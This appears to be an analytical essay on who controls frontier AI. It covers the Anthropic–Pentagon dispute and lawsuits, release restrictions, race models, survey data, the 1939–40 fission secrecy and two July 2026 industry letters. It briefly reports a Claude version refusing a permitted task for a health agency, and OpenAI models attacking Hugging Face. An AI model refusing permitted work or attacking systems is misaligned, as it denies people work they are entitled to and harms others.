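The Google employees who protested Project Maven had much less influence over the Pentagon, which continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but it didn't stop the military from using the technology. Surveys have found that AI researchers tend to distrust militaries, but that isn't evidence about whether refusing military work will be effective.

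### Two uses that Anthropic refused

By 2025, frontier companies were competing for military work. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic wanted this work and loosened some of its usual terms, but it kept its prohibitions on using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

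The second refusal was narrower than the Maven protest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. Pentagon policy allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a commander decides to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. The defence secretary can change this policy but must notify Congress within 30 days. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore lets the Pentagon set some of the limits itself.

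US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about it. The company described the episode as a misunderstanding, but Pentagon officials began to doubt whether they could rely on Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, mostly from the later court opinion:

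- In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

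At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to apply this label and to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though a government lawyer later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose so broad a ban.

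Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government stopped buying Claude and switched to other suppliers, which is quite different from the takeover Aschenbrenner predicted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the switch was nearly complete.

### What the staff letters assumed

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". By 27 February, more than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed it. By 2 March it had nearly 900 signatures, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

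The letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." It asked the companies' leaders to put aside their differences and refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight.

The letter implies that company leaders decide what the military can do with frontier AI, provided they act together. The signatories feared the state but didn't assume it would get its way. They also thought staff could influence their leaders, as staff at Google did in 2018. Hundreds of people can sign a letter for different reasons, so each signatory didn't necessarily share its theory of control.

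The letter's signatories recognized that refusal has a real weakness, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If each of the four companies with contracts had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 41%. The signatories wanted to make the refusals depend on one another, so that each company would find it easier to hold out if the others did. The unilateralist's curse in publication follows from the same arithmetic, but here the government is looking for the least cautious developer.

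OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and said it had secured limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* highlights OpenAI's statement that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That remedy was less reassuring than it would have been a month earlier, because Anthropic's experience had shown what might happen to a supplier that fell out with the Pentagon.

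More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, then supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity. In their brief, quoted in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, they argued that current AI can't safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, but accepted that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails". The signatories cared more about having limits than about who imposed them. They defended a company's contract terms because no law set the same limits, which is closer to a belief in corporate governance than to a belief that founders should have the final say.

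Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reports that a coalition wrote to Congress in February, arguing that Americans shouldn't have to rely on a private company as "the last line of defense" for their rights. The coalition wanted lawmakers to question Hegseth and require regular reports on military AI. People who fear the executive can still want a larger role for the state if they trust the legislature, so a single number for a_g leaves out an important disagreement about which branch to trust.

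The February letter had asked for a united refusal, but Google followed OpenAI in late April. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose, The Information reported, although hundreds of its employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Under the contract, the models weren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful operations.

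### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the orders on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case. The judges there weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

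*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covers a 30 July hearing before Judge Lin, where the arguments were about who controls a model after its developer delivers it. The government's lawyer said that a buyer can't inspect a frontier model the way it can take apart a rifle to check it. He argued that each update might contain a new hidden restriction based on a "corporate moral judgment", and mentioned a public health agency whose commercial version of Claude had refused a permitted task.

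Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with Claude after delivery. Its lawyer added that a real saboteur would have promised anything and then done the damage in secret, instead of arguing openly about contract terms. The government said that the company controlled the model through training, while the company said that the military controlled it once it was installed. Each had an interest in saying that the other had control, but both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer shapes the next version and a customer decides how to use the current one.

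The courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the broader 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't remove the risk, because the military needs new versions.

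Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

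So far, the dispute supports only part of the state control theory. The government could punish a supplier and replace it within months, before the courts had finished. But it didn't get Claude without the two limits, and Anthropic remained strong enough to sell shares to the public in November. The case suggests that a company can keep contractual limits if it's prepared to lose the customer, but that the customer can then buy a model with weaker limits from somebody else.

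### The release restrictions of mid-2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that month under its own safeguards. Restrictions in mid-2026 also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These restrictions were a larger step towards state control than the Pentagon dispute, because officials overruled companies' decisions about who outside the government could use their models.

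In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, in place of differing state rules. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with this policy. Six months later the same administration had changed direction and was limiting the release of particular models. Aschenbrenner had predicted roughly this pattern, in which officials neglect the technology until a frightening capability appears.

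Supporters of such restrictions can argue that a company doesn't bear most of the harm from a cyberattack and may know less than intelligence agencies about who is planning one. The security leaders who opposed the June move worried that defenders would lose a tool they needed. In the simple model, that loss is part of k.

The timing also raised suspicion, since the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. Retaliation probably wasn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 was restricted too, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but a political motive in Anthropic's case remains possible. Whatever the motive, someone who fears the state would want published criteria and a right of appeal before accepting a licensing scheme.

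*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) dates the end of the short dispute over Fable to 30 June. A government that can stop a release and then negotiate its return has real power over the company, but much less than it would have if it ran the company. Some people in the industry want the government to have more of this power, and in July 2026 staff at AI companies asked for US help in pacing development.

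### When companies write the rules

A rival worry is state capture, in which companies use the government to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, a licensing system that protects the public can also protect established companies from competitors who can't afford to comply. Critics raised this possibility when Altman proposed licences for powerful AI models to the US Senate in 2023.

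AI companies can influence the rules because they lobby, hire former officials, and know more than officials do about their own models. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. In the United States, a political fund called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that backs stronger safeguards. These companies want different laws, so a victory for one wouldn't necessarily benefit the whole industry, but both sides are spending private money to influence who writes the rules.

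People who expect companies to capture their regulators should be wary of government partnership, though for a different reason than people who fear a takeover. A testing agreement might teach officials to see risks as the company does, and a large contract might make them reluctant to punish it. People who expect capture have more reason to support openness, so that outsiders can check what companies tell the government. They may also want regulators with their own technical staff and budget, disclosure of lobbying, and rules against moving quickly between an agency and the companies it supervises.

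The Pentagon dispute is poor evidence of capture by companies, because officials insisted on their terms and removed a supplier that refused them. Legislation may offer better evidence. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or on their reliability, which left officials and companies to bargain over the limits. People who fear state control will see Anthropic's two prohibitions as a check on the government, while those who fear capture may support the prohibitions but object that a company wrote them.

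## The belief that AI will spread whatever anyone does

It matters little who writes the limits on an AI model if somebody else will soon build an equally capable one without them. People who believe this put q close to 1 in the simple model, so they expect restriction to cost something and achieve almost nothing. They often call AI "inevitable", but that word can cover three separate claims, which support different measures:

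| Claim | Measure people draw from it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AGI | Develop AI as quickly as possible | Getting AGI sooner is better, or at least no more dangerous |
| Nobody can stop others from building it | Stay ahead of less careful rivals | The leader spends its lead on safety, and its presence doesn't make the race worse |
| A capability will spread once it exists | Release models openly | Defenders gain more than attackers, or a delay isn't worth its cost |
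| A capability will spread once it exists | Prepare society's defences | Affordable defences exist, and there is time to build them |

The claim that someone will build AGI is a weak reason to build it quickly. A person who is certain that AGI is coming has no reason to hurry it along unless she also thinks it will do good.

It is hard to stay ahead while releasing models openly. A lead is useless if rivals can copy every advance immediately, so anyone who wants to stay ahead must expect capabilities to spread slowly enough for the lead to matter. Anthropic took a middle position when it restricted Mythos Preview, expecting a short lead.

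The most cautious conclusion to draw from the belief that AI will spread is that society should prepare its defences. Programmers can fix flaws in software, companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and banks can stop identifying customers by voice. These measures help no matter who has the AI, but they take time, so someone who favours them may also want secrecy in the meantime.

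### What 4,260 researchers said

The University College London survey is the largest source of evidence on how many AI researchers think AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 articles that AI researchers had posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and identified 165,226 authors. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed responses from the 4,260 people who completed the survey and gave consent, 4.3% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.

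About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. A quarter worked in the United States and 8% in China. The survey was only in English. It is therefore better evidence about academics who publish in English than about the staff of frontier companies.

In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question did not define AGI or give a date, so a person who expected it in 2028 and one who expected it in 2200 could both agree. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, a view consistent with believing that AGI is inevitable. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*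 (2025) points out that researchers answered the UCL survey before reasoning models arrived, so opinions may have changed since.

Respondents who called AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and the link was statistically significant. But according to Tech Brew, only 29% of all respondents wanted this, while about 40% were against it. Even if all of that 29% thought AGI inevitable, at least 22% of the sample must have thought it inevitable without wanting the fastest possible development. That 22% is more than four in ten of those who thought AGI inevitable. People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to think that AI's benefits exceed its risks, so general enthusiasm for AI might explain both their belief in inevitability and their support for speed.

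The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this work herself after automated methods had proved unhelpful. The answers differed between people who thought AGI inevitable and people who didn't:

| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
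|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

The believers were therefore keener on speed and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, although the people who favoured speed may not be the ones who named these worries. The team tested many kinds of worry against several characteristics, which tends to produce a few differences by chance, but the difference in worry about hype is probably too large to be one of them. Only 0.2% of respondents named geopolitics as their main worry, even though politicians and executives often cite competition with China as a reason for speed.

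Most respondents wanted open-source models, a term the survey didn't define, and most objected to industry's influence on research. They may have expected secrecy to fail, or feared that it would succeed and leave a few companies in charge. The survey's question about AGI can't show which, because it was about whether AGI will arrive, not whether it will spread. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says the results show "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research", which is broader than what the survey measured. We still don't know how many AI researchers believe that AI will spread whatever anyone does.

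### What researchers told Jasmine Sun in private

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley culture, has asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they build something they consider dangerous. She described these off-the-record conversations, each about an hour long, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Some of the researchers thought that AI would displace millions of workers and that there was perhaps a 10% chance it would kill everyone.

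Sun thought their most common reason was hope that AI would cure diseases and make everyone richer. But she also found "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", a belief that somebody will build AGI and then superintelligence whatever any one person does. She summarised the reasoning as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A worried Anthropic employee might think that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and that they could at least help make a safer product by staying. The employee might also want a financial stake in the future they expect.

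This reasoning relies on the claim that nobody can stop the others, and it leads people to join or stay at a company. It has little bearing on whether the company should publish its models. Sun's account is useful because people may be franker in private than in a survey or a Senate hearing. But she didn't report how many people held each view, some of them were her friends, and nobody else can check what they said.

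Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether some of these people were only posturing. Sun agreed that they exaggerate but took their beliefs seriously because those beliefs affect where people choose to work. A doctoral student at Berkeley had told her that about half the student's cohort were graduating early to get jobs at AI companies.

Sun herself doesn't think the path of technology is fixed. She argued that because so few people can build frontier AI, their personal beliefs affect what companies build and whom they sell it to. She cited $100 million pay packages for leading researchers as evidence of this scarcity. Such pay weakens a leading researcher's excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, since a company wouldn't pay so much for someone it could easily replace. The excuse is more plausible from an ordinary engineer.

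### When "someone else will" is a good argument

Suppose a safety-minded group is sure that somebody will build AGI. The group thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if an existing developer builds it first and 10% if the group does. If the group joins the race, it has a one-in-four chance of building AGI first, so joining reduces the total risk from 20% to 17.5% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%).

If the new competitor makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 24%, the total becomes 20.5%. The group has then made things worse by joining, even though it is twice as careful as anyone else. In this example, joining helps only if the others' risk stays below about 23%. The group could also make the others safer. For example, at least eleven companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, though this doesn't show how much safer they became.

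The argument therefore holds only if a rival would go ahead and would probably succeed about as soon as the group. The group must also be safer than the rival by enough to make up for any extra haste the group adds, and it must have no better use for its effort, such as working for an agreement that would slow everyone down.

People who act on the belief that AI will spread anyway can make it true. OpenAI's founders used this argument against Google, and Musk used it again for xAI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Musk's explanation from June 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and reports that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. By the time Sun gave her interview, xAI was one of the companies she listed as a reason for an Anthropic employee to keep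 working.

*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that this reasoning influences some people but doubts that it is the main cause of the race. It puts more weight on ordinary human failings, such as optimism about one's own project and getting used to horrifying risks. It also points out that AI researchers now say China would do it first, but people gave a different reason when OpenAI began. The argument about China could still be correct, but it can't explain the original decision.

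### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how such a race affects safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

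Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster harms every team equally.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It will want to do so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the value of letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e. A smaller lead or greater enmity (e) forces it to take more risk.

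If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With e at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know all capabilities | Teams know none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% | 20% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts, so the comparisons between them are more useful. Extra teams make a disaster more likely, and the danger is greater when taking risks matters more than skill. Reducing enmity lowers the danger. In the first row, halving e lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when capabilities are known.

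The model also shows that the "someone else will" argument may be right for one company and wrong for another. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, all known, and e is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader withdraws, the remaining two are almost level and the chance rises to 95%. If the team in second place withdraws instead, the leader has more room for safety and the chance falls to 65%. In this model, a company can reasonably say that leaving would make the race more dangerous if it has a long lead, but not if it is close behind the leader.

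This conclusion depends on two simplifications. In the model, all the teams care equally about safety, which leaves out the main reason people give for staying in the race, that their own company is more careful than the rest. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't slow down if the others do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the second simplification. In its model, two companies can switch at any time to any speed between a complete pause and a full race, and faster development brings a greater risk of disaster. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, racing and slowing down together are both stable, meaning neither company would gain by changing course alone. The companies can sustain a joint slowdown more easily if safety research progresses faster or if they are more patient.

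Expectations can determine the outcome in the intermediate case. Suppose each company values slowing together at 10, racing alone at 8, racing together at 4, and slowing alone at 0. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is less than one-third likely to race, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. Both would be better off slowing together, but a widespread belief that the other side will never slow down is enough to prevent it. A public statement like Amodei's September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier" could help in this situation if rivals believed it.

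*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A shared disaster harms a player just as much whoever causes it, so fear of the disaster is no reason to let a rival go first. A player would have a reason if slowing down could make the disaster less likely. The models' results differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether restraint by one side reduces the danger or only changes who creates it.

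Models of AI competition also differ on whether rivals are safer knowing more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a later model of two companies that can adjust their speed, hidden capabilities make joint slowing harder to sustain. Both results are plausible, because knowing that a rival is close encourages haste if there is no agreement, but a company that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether its rival is doing the same.

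### The critics' case

Fisher and Severini question the confidence that AGI is coming. They argue that this belief depends on philosophical assumptions as well as technical knowledge: that people can build and recognise intelligence that isn't biological, that past trends are a good guide to the long term, and that technological progress will stay exponential. They cite work in economics suggesting that research productivity has halved about every 13 years, which would make continued rapid growth harder.

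Fisher and Severini's examples also show sceptics being too confident. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a curve to early internet use that levelled off at about 72%, but use in the United States later passed 90%. AI has advanced so quickly since their paper appeared in January 2025 that it is now harder to doubt that AGI will arrive. Their warning that believers will race to be first doesn't depend on such doubts, and rapid progress may make it more relevant.

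Other critics ask who benefits from talk of inevitability. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that such talk makes risky business decisions look necessary and attracts money for data centres. Promoters can treat setbacks as obstacles on the way to a certain future and change the date without giving up the prediction. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, analysed more than 1,200 texts and other items about AI. They observe that the "someone else" who will build AI is often an enemy nation.

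Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the most direct attack on this version of the argument in 2025, when he called the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction (reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting this story are in the West. He thought the actual race to AGI was mostly between American companies. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that a race to AGI was under way, although they saw the rhetoric moving in that direction.

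This belief has affected policy whether or not it is accurate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view shared by Republicans and Democrats that regulation must not hamper America's ability to outcompete China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Here the belief that others can't be stopped supports speed and weaker rules, with no mention of publishing models.

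Defenders of the race argument can reply that a claim may be true even if the people who make it profit from it, so evidence about who benefits is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it. They can also argue that China may have started to compete in earnest since talk of a race began, perhaps partly because of that talk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a Bank of China plan to invest one trillion yuan and reported warnings to Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States. These show that China takes AI seriously, but not that it is racing to build AGI.

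Another reply is that competition among American companies is enough to support the argument, since any company that stops will still have rivals. This is a good reply for one company, but it undermines the claim that nobody can stop the others. If most of the leading competitors are American, one government has legal power over them, and in mid-2026 that government showed it could restrict the release of their models. The belief in unstoppable rivals is therefore more convincing when the rivals are in several countries, which may be one reason its supporters talk so much about China.

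*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several of their leaders dismissed concerns about safety. This supports the idea that somebody will always keep trying to build AGI. But few programmes can afford the computing power for frontier models, and a law that stopped only the largest developers might still delay AGI by years.

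### What the open-weight lag shows

The main evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly is that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months, according to estimates by the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI. Under present conditions, a company that keeps a model secret can't expect to be the only one with those capabilities for long.

These estimates usually count from a closed model's release, but companies often use models internally before then. Anthropic allowed wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before it announced the model. If an open-weight model matched Mythos four months after the announcement, it would do so about five and a half months after Anthropic's staff gained wide access to the early version. The difference could be much larger if companies begin to keep their best models to themselves. Half of Field and colleagues'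 interviewees who had a clear view on this expected companies to do so.

The lag also reflects people's choices to help capabilities spread. A small number of companies, many of them Chinese, spend large sums on training models and then publish the weights. Developers learn from published research, hire one another's staff, and can train their own models on the answers of a rival's model. Companies and governments could restrict all of these practices. The short lag shows that AI does spread, but not that it will spread whatever anyone does.

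Such restrictions might not work. A single company that kept publishing could undo the caution of all the others, and American rules don't bind Chinese developers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that challenged American companies' costly approach. Many American firms tried to shut it out, according to Vertesi and colleagues, yet Chinese companies continued to release strong models.

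A model whose weights are already public is almost certain to spread. Spread is least certain for the most capable systems, because training one takes a great many chips, and running one often does too. Even if today's models will reach everyone, it may be wrong to assume the same of a system that only three or four organisations can afford to run.

### The fission secrets of 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the same argument before the Second World War. German chemists reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, they could cause a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to withhold such results from Nazi Germany.

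Szilard and Enrico Fermi's groups at Columbia University found the extra neutrons in March and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Joliot-Curie's team published its own finding that month. When Szilard's colleagues proposed a general agreement to withhold results, Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already reported related American work. In April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Before the end of the month, German physicists had alerted their army and the education ministry to the possibilities, and the ministry had called a meeting. The Columbia groups gave up and published too.

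The attempt failed because one capable group, Joliot-Curie's, refused to join. His choice fits the unilateralist's curse, and he justified it partly by saying that others were already talking, which is a version of "someone else will".

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the Columbia group's finding that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. If the Germans had read Fermi's figure, they might have looked harder for the error. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected impurities and the army considered purer graphite too expensive.

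American scientists also set up a committee in 1940 to review papers on fission before publication. The committee came too late to stop Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson from publishing their discovery of element 93 that June, and British physicists protested the publication. Work on the next element, plutonium, stayed out of the journals until after the war.

Secrecy about fission research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

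The graphite measurement is evidence against the strongest form of the diffusion belief, because withholding one result may have kept a rival on a worse approach for years. Only a few laboratories could make the measurement, and the one that did it well agreed not to publish. Repeating this would be harder for AI developers, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets a working system, whereas a spy who learned Fermi's figure still needed tonnes of graphite and uranium. Rivals can also infer, as Flerov did, that important work has become secret when a frontier company suddenly stops publishing.

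## Two industry letters of July 2026 compared

People in the AI industry often reveal their beliefs about who controls technology when they ask a government for something. Two groups did this in July 2026. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing, or "pacing", the automation of AI research.

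Both groups had just learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and they drew different lessons from it. Nvidia, the chipmaker that promoted the first letter, argued that defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta who signed the second letter, called the attack a "clear and undeniable warning sign" that people needed more time to work on alignment and controls.

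### How to code a public statement

Social scientists use a method called coding to turn a text into categories that other people can check. To look for a theory of control, a coder could proceed as follows:

1. Split the text into claims, each containing one assertion or request.
2. For each claim, record who the writers say controls AI, what danger follows and what measure they want. If the text gives no answer, record that.
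3. Note whether the claim is about who does or will decide, or only about who should.
4. Have a second person code the same claims without seeing the first person's answers.

Here are the results of the first two steps for the main claims in each letter:

| Letter | Words | Who controls AI | Danger | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weights | "in the hands of a few providers" | A few companies, if closed models dominate | Single points of failure, weak competition | Openness |
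| Open Weights | "beyond the original developer's control" | Whoever downloads the weights | Altered versions that are hard to trace | None, except that a ban would be wrong |
| Open Weights | "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" | Attackers as well as developers | Cyberattacks | Openness |
| Open Weights | "premature restrictions on open models" | Policymakers, if they choose to act | Less competition, innovation moving abroad | Restraint by government |
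| Pacing | "beyond our ability to understand or control" | Possibly nobody | AI that improves faster than people can oversee it | An option to buy time |
| Pacing | "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | No single company or country | Everyone continues because the others do | Coordination |
| Pacing | "support an international effort" | No answer | No answer | Government partnership |

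The Open Weights signatories recommend openness but do not seem to believe that diffusion is inevitable, so a coder could misread their beliefs from the recommendation alone. They write that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion", and they ask the government to expand access to computing power and invest in shared training data. They would have less reason to ask for this if they thought AI would spread whatever anyone did. They mainly fear that a few companies will control AI through closed models. In the simple model, that is a reason for openness based on a high a_f rather than a high q.

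*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't fit any of the four theories well. Its signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who would be among the people in charge if the founder-control theory were true. Yet by signing, they agreed that no company can easily slow down alone. That view is closest to Dafoe's idea that competition selects which technologies survive, whatever any one group wants.

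The Pacing letter also leaves out who would decide when to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her signatory comment that this decision is separate from building the tools and needs broad international consensus. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, Amodei has proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test frontier models and stop a dangerous release. A coder shouldn't attribute his proposal to the letter, because more than a thousand other people signed without endorsing it.

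### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders sort 20 claims by who controls AI. The first assigns 10 to companies, 6 to governments and 4 to nobody. The second assigns 8, 6 and 6. They agree on 15 of the 20 claims, or 75%.

They would agree on some claims even if they handed out their labels at random. The chance that both would choose companies is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. For governments it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and for nobody it is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. That makes 35% agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the coders achieved:

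κ = (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A kappa of 0.62 counts as "substantial" by a common rule of thumb, but with only 20 claims the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost everything. If there are only two labels and both coders use one of them for 90% of the claims, they should agree 82% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

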